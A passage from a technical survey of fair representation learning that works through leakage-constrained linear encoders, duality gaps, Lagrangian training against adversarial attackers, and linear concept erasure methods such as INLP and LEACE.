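The gap is never negative. For convex problems it is zero under mild conditions, for example when some candidate's leakage is strictly below the limit. The linear encoder problem isn't convex, so its gap can be zero but isn't guaranteed to be.

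The bound is useful even when there is a gap. A designer who has found the diagonal by another method knows from the dual problem that further search can raise utility by at most 0.5. Zhao and colleagues use the same reasoning to derive an upper limit on utility for each level of leakage, and their predictors and attackers need not be linear in the raw data. They show that some encoder attains this limit if the features follow a Gaussian distribution.

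### Closing the gap with noise

The encoders so far either keep a direction or discard it. With noise, an encoder can keep part of one. Suppose that it outputs z = x₁ + n, where n is independent random noise with variance 1/3. The variance of z is 4/3 and its covariance with x₁ is 1, so the best linear predictor explains 1/(4/3) = 3/4 of the variance of x₁. This gives

u_y = 4 × 3/4 = 3 and u_s = 2 × 3/4 = 1.5.

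The noisy encoder leaks as much as the diagonal one, but its utility is 3 instead of 2.5. This utility equals the bound from the dual problem, so the gap disappears.

Adding noise can improve an encoder because it reduces the leakage of x₁ without bringing in any x₂. The diagonal encoder instead stays within the limit by mixing x₁ with x₂. Each unit of utility from x₂ comes with a full unit of leakage, compared with half a unit for x₁.

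Noise cannot push utility above the bound, because the bound follows from the minimum of the weighted objective, which noise does not change. The objective is a sum of the eigenvalues of B, each multiplied by the share of its eigenvector that the encoder keeps. Noise allows fractional shares, but the sum is still smallest when the encoder keeps every eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue in full and discards the others.

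The table gives the highest utility in the example under different limits.

| Highest leakage allowed | Weighted solutions | Noiseless linear encoders | Linear encoders with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2.5 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The last column equals the bound from the dual problem in every row, so the difference between the last two columns is the duality gap. At leakages of 2 and 3 the gap is zero, and the weighted problem finds the best encoder.

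The figures for noisy encoders assume that the encoder releases each record only once. An attacker who obtains several copies, each with fresh noise, can average them to cancel part of the noise. Averaging four copies reduces the noise variance from 1/3 to 1/12 and raises the leakage from 1.5 to about 1.85.

### Tossing a coin between encoders

Another way to close the gap is to choose at random between two encoders. Zhao and colleagues use this construction to prove that the attainable region is convex when encoders may be random. They prove it separately for classification, where mutual information measures utility and leakage, and for regression, where explained variance does.

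The proof starts with any two encoders, whose outputs are Z₀ and Z₁. For each record, the combined encoder draws a random number S that is independent of the data. With probability u it outputs Z₀, and otherwise Z₁. It also includes S in the representation, so that everyone who receives the output knows which encoder produced it. Write Z′ for the chosen output. The mutual information I between the target and the whole representation is then

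I(Y; Z′, S) = I(Y; S) + I(Y; Z′ | S) = 0 + u I(Y; Z₀) + (1 − u) I(Y; Z₁).

The first term is zero because S is independent of the target. Utility is therefore the weighted average of the two encoders' utilities and, by the same calculation for the sensitive attribute, leakage is the weighted average of their leakages. As u goes from 0 to 1, the combined encoder's leakage and utility trace the straight line between the two original points. The region contains the line between any two of its points, so it is convex and its boundary never curves inward.

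For regression, the proof splits the variance of the best prediction into the variance within each value of S and the variance between them. The second part is again zero, which leaves the weighted average.

Including S matters because, without it, a linear predictor has to use the same weight for x₁ and x₂. Suppose that an encoder outputs x₁ with probability 3/4 and x₂ otherwise, in the same position and without a label. Averaging the two encoders' results with these probabilities would give utility 3.25 and leakage 1.75. The unlabeled encoder instead has utility of only about 2.3 and leakage of about 1.2, which is not on the straight line between the two encoders.

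With linear predictors, even adding S as an extra number doesn't help, because a linear model can't use it to switch between two sets of weights. The encoder can instead give each original encoder its own positions in z and fill the unused positions with zeros. If the inputs have mean zero, the two blocks are uncorrelated, and each contributes its share of the explained variance. Utility and leakage are then the averages needed for the proof.

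In the example, the designer can output x₁ with probability 3/4 and zero otherwise. Utility is then 3/4 of 4, or 3, and leakage is 3/4 of 2, or 1.5, the same as with noise. But this method reveals x₁ exactly for three people in four and hides it completely for the fourth, while noise blurs it for everyone. An average such as J_s doesn't capture this difference.

The construction also works with already trained encoders. On the Adult data, Zhao and colleagues found that an ordinary neural network's representation carried 0.216 bits of information about income and 0.092 about gender. An adversarially trained version carried 0.202 and 0.068. Choosing between the two networks with a fair coin toss would give 0.209 and 0.080 without further training.

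Randomising helps only where the edge of the noiseless region curves inward, because a mixture is worse than a single well-chosen encoder where the edge curves outward. In the earlier example with s = x₁ and y = 0.6 x₁ + 0.8 x₂, a fair coin toss between the two ends of the frontier gives a utility of 0.82 and a leakage of 0.18, while a noiseless encoder with the same leakage reaches about 0.96.

### When every limit has its own weight

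The earlier example has no duality gap because the target and the sensitive attribute are each a single number and their covariance vectors, c_y and c_s, point in different directions. In such cases, a suitable λ exists for every limit from α_min up to, but not including, α_max. The encoder approaches α_max as λ goes to 1.

This is because the encoder then changes gradually with λ. With a single target, the matrix B has at most one negative eigenvalue, and it has at least one for every λ below 1 because some direction at right angles to c_s still carries utility and so has a negative net cost. The encoder therefore always keeps exactly one direction, which turns continuously as λ rises.

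Leakage therefore changes without jumps, and it goes to zero as λ approaches 1. The direction the encoder keeps adds λu_s − (1 − λ)u_y to the objective. This amount is negative, so u_s must be smaller than u_y(1 − λ)/λ, which shrinks to zero. Because leakage changes continuously, it takes every value between its initial value and zero.

If c_y and c_s are neither collinear nor at right angles, the frontier is an arc of an ellipse, and each point on it has its own tangent line and so its own λ. If the two vectors are collinear, the ellipse flattens into a straight line, and at a single value of λ the encoder switches from keeping everything useful to keeping nothing.

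The argument extends to a sensitive attribute with several components, as long as c_y is not a linear combination of their covariance vectors. It can fail with several independent targets, because B may then have several negative eigenvalues. As λ rises, one of them can reach zero, and z loses a dimension. At that value of λ, the lost direction's weighted leakage equals its weighted utility, so if the direction was useful, it also leaked something. Losing it removes both amounts at once, so leakage drops abruptly and the weighted problem skips the values in between.

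When the target and the sensitive attribute are both yes-or-no, like income and gender in the Adult data, each counts as a single number, so adjusting λ is enough to reach every leakage limit unless their covariance vectors are collinear. Designers need to check more carefully when the target has many categories.

### What experiments have found

Sadeghi and colleagues note that a given α may have no corresponding λ, but that in practice all values between α_min and α_max appear reachable. They base this on two plots of the attacker's error against λ.

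The first plot uses 4,000 artificial data points drawn from a mixture of four Gaussian distributions, one for each combination of two shapes and two colours. Shape was the target and colour was the sensitive attribute. As λ went from 0 to 1, the attacker's error on the training data covered its whole range. The theory predicts this because both attributes have only two values, so the result gives little information about harder cases.

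The other plot is for the CIFAR-100 images, where the encoder has to keep the broad group and hide the exact class. Here too the training errors appeared to cover the whole range, even though the best size of z fell from 19 numbers at small λ to one at large λ, and leakage must jump whenever z loses a dimension. The jumps were probably too small to see, since the plot's axis runs only from 0.87 to 1 and 18 jumps within it would average less than 0.01 each. A designer could ignore gaps of that size. On the test data, the attacker's errors did not cover the same range in either experiment, because the limits came from the covariances of the training sample.

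In their later work with kernel methods, *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning*, Sadeghi and colleagues again chose the weighted problem, partly because its solutions also solve the constrained problem and partly because even the weighted version is hard. They trained encoders on four datasets, one artificial and three real, using 70 values of λ for each real dataset. The encoders covered almost the whole frontier on every dataset except Folktables-NY, a set of New York census records, where part of the frontier was missing. They suggest that the cause may be scalarisation, the combining of two objectives into one weighted sum.

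The results on the three real datasets are consistent with that suggestion. In the New York records, the target has four employment categories, and z starts with three numbers and can lose dimensions as λ rises. In the Washington census records and the CelebA photographs of celebrities, the target has two values and z is a single number for every λ. The encoders covered almost the whole frontier in both of these datasets.

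This is still weak evidence. The artificial dataset had 16 target categories and a z that shrank from 15 numbers, yet its frontier was almost complete. Other causes are also possible. The census plots show accuracy and a measure of unfairness, but training optimised two measures of statistical dependence, so a smooth path in the optimised measures could leave a hole in the plotted ones. Seventy values of λ may also be too few if leakage changes quickly over a narrow range. Solving the constrained problem on the same records would help settle the question. The paper leaves studying the two separate objectives to future work.

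### One weight for many solutions

A convex region can still have straight edges, which cause a different problem. In the example with noise, all encoders on the edge between leakage 0 and leakage 2 tie at λ = 2/3. There is no duality gap, but solving the weighted problem does not single out the encoder with leakage 1.5 from the others on that edge. The edge between leakage 2 and leakage 3 has the same problem at λ = 1/2. At every other λ, the solution is at a corner.

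The same thing happens in the information bottleneck, a data compression method with no sensitive attribute. The encoder turns an input X into a representation T that should carry as much information as possible about a target Y but little about X as a whole. The constrained form maximises I(Y; T) subject to I(X; T) ≤ r, where r is the permitted amount of information about X. The usual weighted form maximises I(Y; T) − β I(X; T), with β between 0 and 1.

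Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, showed that the weighted form fails when Y is a function of X. Y is often a function of X in classification, because each input usually has one correct label, and in most training sets, because each input occurs only once.

Their argument uses two limits. The information T carries about Y cannot exceed the information T carries about X, and it cannot exceed the entropy of Y, which is the total amount of information in Y. If Y is a function of X, the best encoders reach whichever limit is lower. On the frontier, I(Y; T) therefore equals I(X; T) until it reaches the entropy of Y, and then stays constant. These two straight segments meet at a corner, where T is a copy of the label Y.

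For every β strictly between 0 and 1, the corner is the only optimal point. At β = 1 all points on the rising line tie, and at β = 0 all points on the flat line tie. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, so the label contains about 3.3 bits, and the designer wants to pass on only 2 bits. An encoder can do this by outputting the label with probability 0.6 and a blank otherwise. But for any β below 1, every optimal encoder passes on all 3.3 bits.

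Kolchinsky and colleagues show that a little noise in the labels doesn't remove the problem, because all the weighted solutions remain close to the corner when Y is only nearly a function of X. They also note that every point on the frontier has trivial solutions, which are random mixtures of two very simple encoders. A representation on the frontier is therefore not necessarily an interesting summary of the data.

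They square the penalty and maximise I(Y; T) − β I(X; T)². The penalty for one more bit then rises with the number of bits the encoder already passes on, instead of staying constant. On the rising line, where both amounts of information equal r, the objective becomes r − βr², which is largest at r = 1/(2β). Each amount of information up to the entropy of Y now has its own β, such as 0.25 for 2 bits.

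Rodríguez Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2019), in *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian*, extend this to a family of penalties that apply a convex function, such as the square, to I(X; T). If the designer knows the shape of the frontier, as when Y is a function of X, a formula gives the exact multiplier for a desired r, so a single optimisation replaces a search over many values of β. For frontiers of unknown shape, they propose an exponential penalty that approximately achieves the desired r. Experiments on images of handwritten digits and on a set of questions sorted by type support the results.

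The same idea works for the linear encoders with two inputs. Suppose the designer maximises u_y − βu_s² with β = 1 and allows no noise. The diagonal encoder scores 2.5 − 1.5² = 0.25. Keeping x₁ scores 4 − 2² = 0, a constant output also scores 0, and keeping both inputs scores 5 − 3² = −4. For a general direction the score is cos²θ − cos⁴θ, which is highest when cos²θ = 1/2. The best encoders are therefore the diagonals, which no λ could return.

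Geometrically, the curved penalty replaces the sliding straight line with a curve that can reach into the bay if it bends enough. The squared penalty still misses leakages between 1 and 4/3, which need a steeper penalty such as the cube. If the designer allows noise, the squared penalty with β = 2/3 selects the point on the straight edge with a leakage of 1.5 and a utility of 3.

The squared penalty makes the computation harder. With a constant weight on leakage, the objective is a sum of separate terms, one for each direction, so the eigenvectors of B give a global optimum. With a squared penalty, the penalty for keeping one direction depends on how much the others leak. The designer then has to search for the best encoder numerically, with no guarantee of finding a global optimum.

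## Training to a chosen leakage limit

A designer often knows how much leakage is acceptable but not which weight λ produces it. For a linear encoder, the weighted problem is quick to re-solve, so the designer can try values of λ until the attacker's error reaches the limit. For a neural network, each new λ requires another full training run, so adjusting λ during training usually takes less computation.

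### Searching for the weight by bisection

Sadeghi and colleagues search for λ by bisection, which repeatedly halves the interval that may contain the right value. The designer supplies the data, a limit α between α_min and α_max, and a tolerance. The steps are:

1. Start with the interval from 0 to 1 and set λ to its midpoint, 1/2.
2. Compute the best encoder for this λ and its attacker error J_s.
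3. If J_s is below α by more than the tolerance, the encoder leaks too much. Make λ the lower end of the interval and move to the new midpoint.
4. If J_s is above α by more than the tolerance, the encoder is stricter than it needs to be. Make λ the upper end and move to the new midpoint.
5. Repeat from step 2 until J_s is within the tolerance of α.

The search relies on the fact that raising λ never lowers the attacker's error. To prove this, write μ = λ/(1 − λ) for the price of leakage, as before. Let G be the best encoder at price μ and G′ the best at a higher price μ′. Each is at least as good as the other at its own price:

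J_y(G) − μ J_s(G) ≤ J_y(G′) − μ J_s(G′),

J_y(G′) − μ′ J_s(G′) ≤ J_y(G) − μ′ J_s(G).

Adding the two lines cancels the target errors and leaves (μ′ − μ)[J_s(G′) − J_s(G)] ≥ 0, so the attacker's error is at least as high with G′ as with G.

In the earlier example, where s = x₁ and y = 0.6 x₁ + 0.8 x₂, a designer who accepts 5% leakage sets α = 0.95, here with a tolerance of 0.005. The attacker's error is 0.900 at λ = 0.5, which is too low, and 0.980 at λ = 0.75, which is too high. At λ = 0.625 it is 0.948, which is within the tolerance, so the search stops. This encoder leaks 5.2%, slightly more than the designer wanted, because the tolerance applies on both sides of α. Raising α by the tolerance before the search prevents this.

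The search can also run forever. In the example with y = (2x₁, x₂) and s = (√2 x₁, x₂), the designer wanted an attacker error of at least 1.5. Bisection then goes as follows:

| Step | λ | Encoder keeps | Attacker error | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | x₁ | 1 | raise λ |
| 2 | 0.75 | nothing | 3 | lower λ |
| 3 | 0.625 | x₁ | 1 | raise λ |
| 4 | 0.6875 | nothing | 3 | lower λ |
| 5 | 0.65625 | x₁ | 1 | raise λ |

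The values of λ converge to 2/3, where z loses a dimension and the leakage jumps. The attacker's error keeps alternating between 1 and 3, so the loop never ends if the tolerance is 0.5 or less.

The program therefore needs a maximum number of steps and a rule for what to return. The encoder at the upper end of the interval always meets the limit, but here it outputs a constant and has no utility. Choosing at random between this encoder and the one at the lower end closes the duality gap.

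With deep networks, the attacker's error can fall when λ rises, because training may stop at a poor solution for one λ and a good one for the next. The search relies on the assumption that this doesn't happen.

### Adjusting the weight during training

The alternative starts from the Lagrangian of the constrained problem,

J_y + μ(α − J_s),

and changes μ, the multiplier, along with the encoder. The encoder takes a small gradient step that lowers this expression for the current μ. The multiplier then takes a step in the opposite sense:

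μ ← max(0, μ + η(α − J_s)),

where η is a step size. While the attacker's error is below α, the limit is broken and μ rises, which puts more weight on hiding s. Once the error is above α, μ falls and the encoder can recover some utility. If training settles with μ above zero, J_s must equal α. With η = 0, the multiplier never moves and the method reduces to a fixed weight.

Song, Kalluri and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Controllable Fair Representations*, applied this idea to neural encoders whose output goes to users with unknown tasks. With no particular target to predict, they measure utility by the information that z carries about x beyond what s already provides. Their problem is

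maximise I(x; z | s), subject to I(z; s) < ε.

Both quantities are hard to compute for a neural encoder, so the method uses substitutes. It replaces utility with a reconstruction loss, which measures how badly a second network recovers x from z and s. It replaces leakage with two quantities, C₁ and C₂, each with its own limit.

C₁ measures how far the distribution of z for each record departs from a fixed distribution. It is never smaller than the true leakage, so a limit on C₁ also limits the leakage. But the same limit caps the information that z can carry about x, so a tight limit destroys utility. C₂ measures how much better a trained attacker predicts s from z than from the overall frequencies of s. It interferes less with utility, but it is a reliable upper bound only if the attacker is optimal. If the attacker's average log-probability for s is ℓ below the best possible, the true leakage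 can exceed C₂ by as much as ℓ.

Song and colleagues prove that their problem has no duality gap if the encoder can be any probability distribution and both limits are above zero. This agrees with the earlier finding that random encoders make the attainable region convex. The proof does not cover the weights of an actual network, because the network may be too small to meet a strict limit or its training may stall. Song and colleagues also keep each multiplier between 0.01 and 100, so training could end with a limit still exceeded.

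In their experiments, leakage stayed within the chosen limits. They trained small networks on the Adult data, on 1,000 German credit records, and on the health records of over 60,000 patients, who fall into 18 groups by age and gender. On the Adult data with a leakage limit of 0.10, the leakage measured on test records was between 0.06 and 0.10, depending on how many steps the attacker took for each encoder step. On the health data with a limit of 0.30, it was between 0.17 and 0.28.

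They also compared one run with adjustable multipliers against a grid of 25 runs with fixed ones. The single run gave more expressive representations with about a twenty-fifth of the computation. Because a grid is an inefficient way to search, they also tried a more careful search on the Adult data with several limits at once, doubling each fixed multiplier from 0.1 until its limit held. This took 12 times the computation of the adjustable version.

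Earlier methods, including those of Zemel and colleagues, Edwards and Storkey, and Madras and colleagues, solve weighted problems with aims similar to those of the constrained problem. Their multiplier μ is fixed, which makes the term με constant, so the limit doesn't affect training and the designer has to find the right weight by hand. Song and colleagues claim that these methods approximate the dual of the constrained problem. This is imprecise, because solving the dual means finding the best multiplier, which these methods don't attempt. The methods also measure leakage in different ways, and the comparison leaves out their losses for predicting a target.

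### Stopping the multiplier from overshooting

Adjusting μ does not by itself close a duality gap. Suppose that z in the two-input example may contain only one number, so the encoder keeps a direction (cos θ, sin θ). With α = 1.5 the Lagrangian is

4 − 3 cos²θ + μ(cos²θ − ½).

When the multiplier μ is below 3, the encoder turns towards x₁ and leakage exceeds the limit. This pushes μ above 3, and the encoder turns away from x₁. Leakage then falls below the limit, so μ decreases again. At μ = 3, every direction gives the same objective value, so training does not keep the encoder at the diagonal, which is the best direction. With small steps, the encoder and μ circle around the solution instead of settling on it.

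The augmented Lagrangian adds a squared penalty, (κ/2)(α − J_s)², where κ is a positive coefficient. For a limit such as J_s ≥ α, the penalty switches off once the limit has enough slack. At μ = 3 the expression near the diagonal becomes

2.5 + (κ/2)(cos²θ − ½)²,

which is smallest at cos²θ = ½. The encoder can now settle on the diagonal, which no fixed λ could return.

Many deep learning researchers instead keep the ordinary Lagrangian and change the multiplier's update. They use what engineers call PI control, adding a term proportional to the latest change in the violation so μ rises more slowly when the violation is shrinking. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, proved that for equality constraints PI control produces the same sequence of models as the augmented Lagrangian, given matching coefficients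 and starting points. For inequalities such as a leakage limit, the two methods have the same stable solutions. The result holds for one gradient step per multiplier update, and for non-convex problems convergence is guaranteed only when training starts near a solution.

A larger κ damps the oscillations and makes more solutions reachable, but too large a κ makes the problem badly conditioned, which slows training. The right value depends on the solution, which is not known in advance. *An Adaptive Augmented Lagrangian Method for Deterministic and Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) describes a method that adjusts κ during training. The method significantly outperformed fixed schedules in an experiment.

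Some limits have no useful gradient. An attacker's accuracy, for example, is based on a count of correct guesses, which a tiny change to the encoder usually doesn't affect. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018) handle such limits with a proxy-Lagrangian in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*. They update the model using a smooth upper bound on the violation, and the multiplier using the true count. The multiplier can use the true count because its update requires only the size of the violation, not its gradient.

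Cotter and colleagues prove their guarantee for a random mixture of models. The mixture needs at most m + 1 models for m limits, so at most two for a single leakage limit. It meets the limit on average, but one of the two models may break it. The proof also assumes a solver that comes close to the global minimum of each non-convex problem, but in practice they use ordinary gradient descent.

### Constraints or fixed penalties

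Fixed weights, or penalties, remain common despite these alternatives. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) calls the penalty method the "de facto default" for enforcing constraints in deep learning. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a fixed weight is often the wrong choice when a requirement is non-negotiable. As with linear encoders, there may be no weight that gives the constrained solution, and finding one that does can take many training runs. They also argue that a stated limit helps accountability because changing it is visible to everyone, whereas lowering a weight relaxes the requirement but looks like routine tuning.

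In one example from Ramirez and colleagues, a network could use at most half of its parameters, and bisection over the penalty weight took seven training runs. In another, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values, spread over six orders of magnitude, first as penalty weights and then as step sizes for the multiplier. None of the weights came within one percentage point of the target, but 15 of the step sizes did. Accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the closest penalty weight.

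They acknowledge that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might well find a suitable weight. The experiment therefore shows only that a good step size is easier to find than a good weight, and penalties may still be able to solve this problem.

Penalties are simple to use because they need only a single loss and a standard optimiser, and moderate tuning may give an acceptable result. Multiplier methods can oscillate, and damping them adds another setting to tune. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge these points and recommend penalties for preferences that have no clear threshold.

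Theory also helps explain why penalties often work. *Lagrange multipliers in Maximum likelihood estimations and Least squares problems with Constraints* (2026) shows that a squared penalty gives nearly the constrained solution when the true multipliers are small, as they tend to be in large samples under certain conditions. According to the paper, this may not hold for deep networks, which can have far more parameters than observations. For a leakage limit, a small multiplier means that tightening the limit reduces utility only slightly. The multiplier in the bisection example is larger, about 1.7 at 5% leakage, so each unit of leakage removed lowers utility by about 1.7 units.

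Penalties can also change during training. *Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach* (2026) proves convergence for a method that solves a sequence of penalty problems. Ramirez and colleagues exempt classical methods that penalise only violations from their criticism, so the dispute is mainly about fixed weights on the constrained quantity itself. For linear encoders, trying another λ takes little compute, so finding solutions that no λ can reach is a better reason to use the constrained form than avoiding tuning.

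### Training against a moving attacker

All these methods need a value for J_s, the error of the best attacker. No formula gives this error for neural networks, so designers train an attacker alongside the encoder. They can update the two in turn, as in Edwards and Storkey's method, or take gradient steps on all the networks at once (simultaneous training).

The difficulty is that the encoder responds to the current attacker, which may not be the best one. A small example shows the effect. Suppose that z = a s + n, where s has variance 1 and n is independent noise with variance σ². The encoder controls a, the attacker guesses wz, and utility plays no role. The attacker's error is

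(1 − wa)² + σ²w².

The encoder hides s at a = 0. Near that point, a gradient step of size η changes a by about −2ηw and w by about 2η(a − σ²w). While w is positive, the encoder keeps lowering a, even past zero. z is then negatively related to s and leaks s again. The attacker's training eventually turns w negative, and the encoder reverses direction.

With σ² = 0.1 and η = 0.1, simultaneous steps make these swings grow by about 1% per step. If the encoder and attacker take turns, the swings shrink by about 1% per step. This damping depends on σ² and disappears as the noise goes to zero. If the attacker were always optimal, small encoder steps would move *a* to zero without any swings.

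A lagging attacker also distorts the multiplier μ. The attacker's error is higher than the best attacker's would be, so the leakage limit appears to hold and μ falls. Designers can detect this by freezing the encoder and training a new attacker from scratch, preferably a stronger one.

Sadeghi and colleagues compared their exact solution with simultaneous gradient descent on their artificial data, where the encoder must keep shape and hide colour. The four Gaussian clouds overlap in three dimensions, with centres at (1, 1, 0), (2, 2, 0), (2, 2.5, 0) and (2.5, 3, 0) and a standard deviation of 0.3 in every direction. They trained encoders on the 4,000 points for values of λ from 0 to 1. They then froze each encoder, trained logistic regressions to predict shape and colour, and measured accuracy on 1,000 new points.

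At small λ the two methods gave similar trade-offs. Sadeghi and colleagues attribute this to the objective being nearly convex in that range. The attacker also has little influence on the encoder when λ is small, so training is close to ordinary prediction of the target. At larger λ gradient descent did worse, although both methods used linear encoders. At λ = 1 every method reduced the attacker's accuracy to 50%, the rate of guessing, but this is a weak test because a constant output would do the same.

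A better linear encoder existed and gradient descent did not find it, so the gap in this comparison comes from the training rather than the model. However, the comparison uses only one artificial dataset, and better-tuned gradient descent might have come closer. Sadeghi and colleagues tried several optimisers and settings on the CIFAR-100 image features, but simultaneous descent was still highly unstable and often got stuck.

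### When a limit fails on new data

An encoder can meet the limit on the training records and exceed it on new ones, because training also fits the encoder to chance patterns in the training records. Suppose a linear encoder keeps k whitened directions whose covariances with s are exactly zero over n training records. The true covariances differ from zero by sampling error, with an expected squared error of roughly Var(s)/n in each direction. An attacker with plenty of new data can then explain about k/n of the variance of s. With 1,000 training records and 100 directions in z, that is about 10%, even though the leakage on the training data was zero.

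*Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) proposes splitting the data in two, training the model's parameters on one part and adjusting the multipliers according to violations on the other. If a limit holds on the first part but not on the second, its multiplier rises. For two versions of the method, the paper proves a bound on the difference between the violation on the second part and the true violation. The bound depends on the number of limits and the number of records in the second part, but not on the model's complexity.

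They tested a simpler version without this guarantee on a classification problem designed to cause overfitting, with 1,000 records and 1,000 features. The classifier had to find at least 97% of the positive cases. Over ten random splits, the two-part method consistently came closer to meeting this limit on test data than training on the pooled data did, though it was slightly less accurate. The improvement was largest for the most complex network.

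A simpler precaution is to leave a margin by training to a stricter limit than the real one, but this reduces utility. In the bisection example, the encoder keeps about 80% of the variance of y when the limit is 3% leakage, compared with about 84% when it is 5%.

A final check on held-out records can show whether the margin was large enough. Suppose the attacker's accuracy must not exceed 55%. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, there is at most a 5% chance that the true accuracy exceeds the accuracy measured on 1,000 records by more than 3.9 percentage points. The encoder therefore passes if the measured accuracy is 51.1% or less. With 10,000 records, the allowance for sampling error falls to 1.2 points.

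This calculation assumes that the held-out records were not used to train the encoder or the attacker, and it covers only the attacker that the designer tested. The allowance must be larger if the designer checks several encoders on the same records and picks one that passes. For 20 encoders and 1,000 records, it rises to 5.5 points. The measured accuracy would then have to be 49.5% or less, which is below chance for an evenly split attribute, so the designer would need more records.

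## Removing all linear trace of an attribute

The strictest leakage limit is α = Var(s), at which no linear attacker does better than a constant guess. An edit that meets this limit is called a linear erasure. This limit is easier to meet than a partial one because the condition becomes a linear equation, which a projection can satisfy exactly without a weight λ or a trained attacker. Most erasure methods edit the output of a pretrained network. Here x is that output and z is the edited version, usually of the same dimension.

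### Erasure as an equation

Suppose z and s have mean zero and the attacker guesses w·z + b. The mean squared error is

Var(s) − 2 w·Cov(z, s) + Var(w·z) + b².

If Cov(z, s) is zero, the second term disappears and the last two can only add to the error, so it can't fall below Var(s). If some number in z does covary with s, the attacker can lower the error by giving that number a small weight of the right sign, because the second term is proportional to the weight and the third to its square, which is much smaller. Linear erasure therefore means zero covariance between s and every number in z.

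When s is a category, zero covariance means that every category has the same average z. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that no linear predictor then beats a constant under any convex loss, including the log loss of logistic regression. A linear predictor's average prediction is the same for every category, and convexity makes its average loss within each category at least as large as the loss from always predicting that average.

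Accuracy is not a convex loss, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. Suppose z is −1 for 90% of women and 9 for the other 10%, and 1 for 90% of men and −9 for the other 10%. Both groups average zero, but guessing "woman" when z is negative and "man" otherwise is right 90% of the time. An attacker trained with squared error or log loss would not find this rule, because its best linear model is a constant.

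For a linear map z = Px, the covariance of z with s is P k_s, where k_s is the vector of covariances between the features x and s. (The earlier c_s is the same vector for whitened features.) The condition is then

P k_s = 0.

This equation is linear in P, so the average of two valid maps is also valid, which was not true of the encoders that meet a partial limit. It requires P to delete one direction for a yes-or-no attribute and at most k − 1 directions for an attribute with k categories. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) works out an extreme case, in which the attribute is a long vector whose covariance matrix with x is invertible. Only P = 0 then satisfies the equation, so erasure deletes the whole representation, however small the covariances are.

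### From hundreds of projections to one

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced an early erasure method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The designer trains a linear classifier to predict s from x, then projects x onto the subspace orthogonal to the classifier's weights. A new linear classifier can usually still predict s from the projected x, so the designer repeats both steps until no linear classifier can.

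After 35 rounds of the method on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing male-biased words from female-biased ones fell from 100% to 49.3%. The method used 300 classifiers on 393,423 short biographies encoded as vectors by BERT, a language model, and accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. Accuracy fell more when the target and the sensitive attribute were strongly associated. In a test on tweets where 80% of the happy ones came from one dialect group and 80% of the sad ones from the other, accuracy at predicting sentiment fell from 84% to 67%, compared with a fall from 76% to 75% when the groups were balanced.

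A small example from Belrose and colleagues helps explain why INLP can remove too much. Let x₁ and s be independent, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let x₂ = x₁ + s. Only x₂ covaries with s, so k_s = (0, 1), and deleting x₂ is enough. But x₂ − x₁ equals s exactly, so INLP with linear regression as its classifier removes the direction (−1, 1). The remaining component, x₁ + x₂ = 2x₁ + s, still explains a fifth of the variance of s, so a second round removes it too and leaves nothing.

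*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) shows that the direction to remove for linear regression is the covariance k_s, whereas INLP starts with the regression weights. The two generally differ when the features are correlated. The paper treats erasure as a game in which an attacker minimises its loss and an eraser chooses an orthogonal projection to maximise it. Removing k_s is the exact solution for linear regression, but the paper gives no exact formula for logistic regression. For that case, its method, R-LACE, lets the eraser remove fractions of directions, which makes the set of choices convex, and then alternates gradient steps for the two players.

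On BERT vectors of the biographies, R-LACE removed one direction and cut accuracy on gender from 99.3% to 52.5%, slightly below the 53.5% from always guessing the more common gender. Accuracy on profession barely changed, from 79.1% to 78.9%. Removing one direction with INLP left gender accuracy at 99.0%, and removing 100 lowered profession accuracy to 71.9%. In the same experiments, BERT models were also trained against an attacker, whose accuracy ended near chance, but new attackers predicted gender with over 99% accuracy.

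*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) presents an even simpler method for a yes-or-no attribute, called Mean Projection. It removes the difference between the two groups' average vectors, which points in the same direction as k_s. One projection protected the attribute about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the similarities between other words less.

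### The smallest edit

The equation P k_s = 0 determines what P deletes but leaves open where P sends everything else. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), by Belrose and colleagues, chooses the P satisfying this equation that keeps z as close to x as possible.

Let ŝ be the best linear guess of s from x, with all variables centred at zero. The part of s that ŝ misses is uncorrelated with every feature. A linear function of x is therefore uncorrelated with s exactly when it is uncorrelated with ŝ. For each feature xᵢ, the closest such function is what remains after regressing xᵢ on ŝ:

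zᵢ = xᵢ − [Cov(xᵢ, s) / Var(ŝ)] ŝ.

So LEACE works out what the best linear attacker would guess and subtracts that guess from every feature in the right proportion. It needs the values of s to fit the map but not to apply it. For attributes with several components, the closed form is

z = x − W⁻¹ΠW(x − E[x]),

where W whitens the features and Π projects onto the directions in which the whitened features covary with s. If the covariance matrix of x has no inverse, a pseudo-inverse takes the place of W⁻¹.

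The resulting map minimises the mean squared distance between z and x among all affine maps that erase s. The regression argument also applies to any weighted combination of features, so the same map is best however the squared changes are weighted.

In the example with x₂ = x₁ + s, the attacker's guess is ŝ = x₂ − x₁ = s. LEACE leaves x₁ unchanged and replaces x₂ with x₂ − s = x₁. The orthogonal projection instead sets x₂ to zero.

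| Original (x₁, x₂) | s | Orthogonal projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
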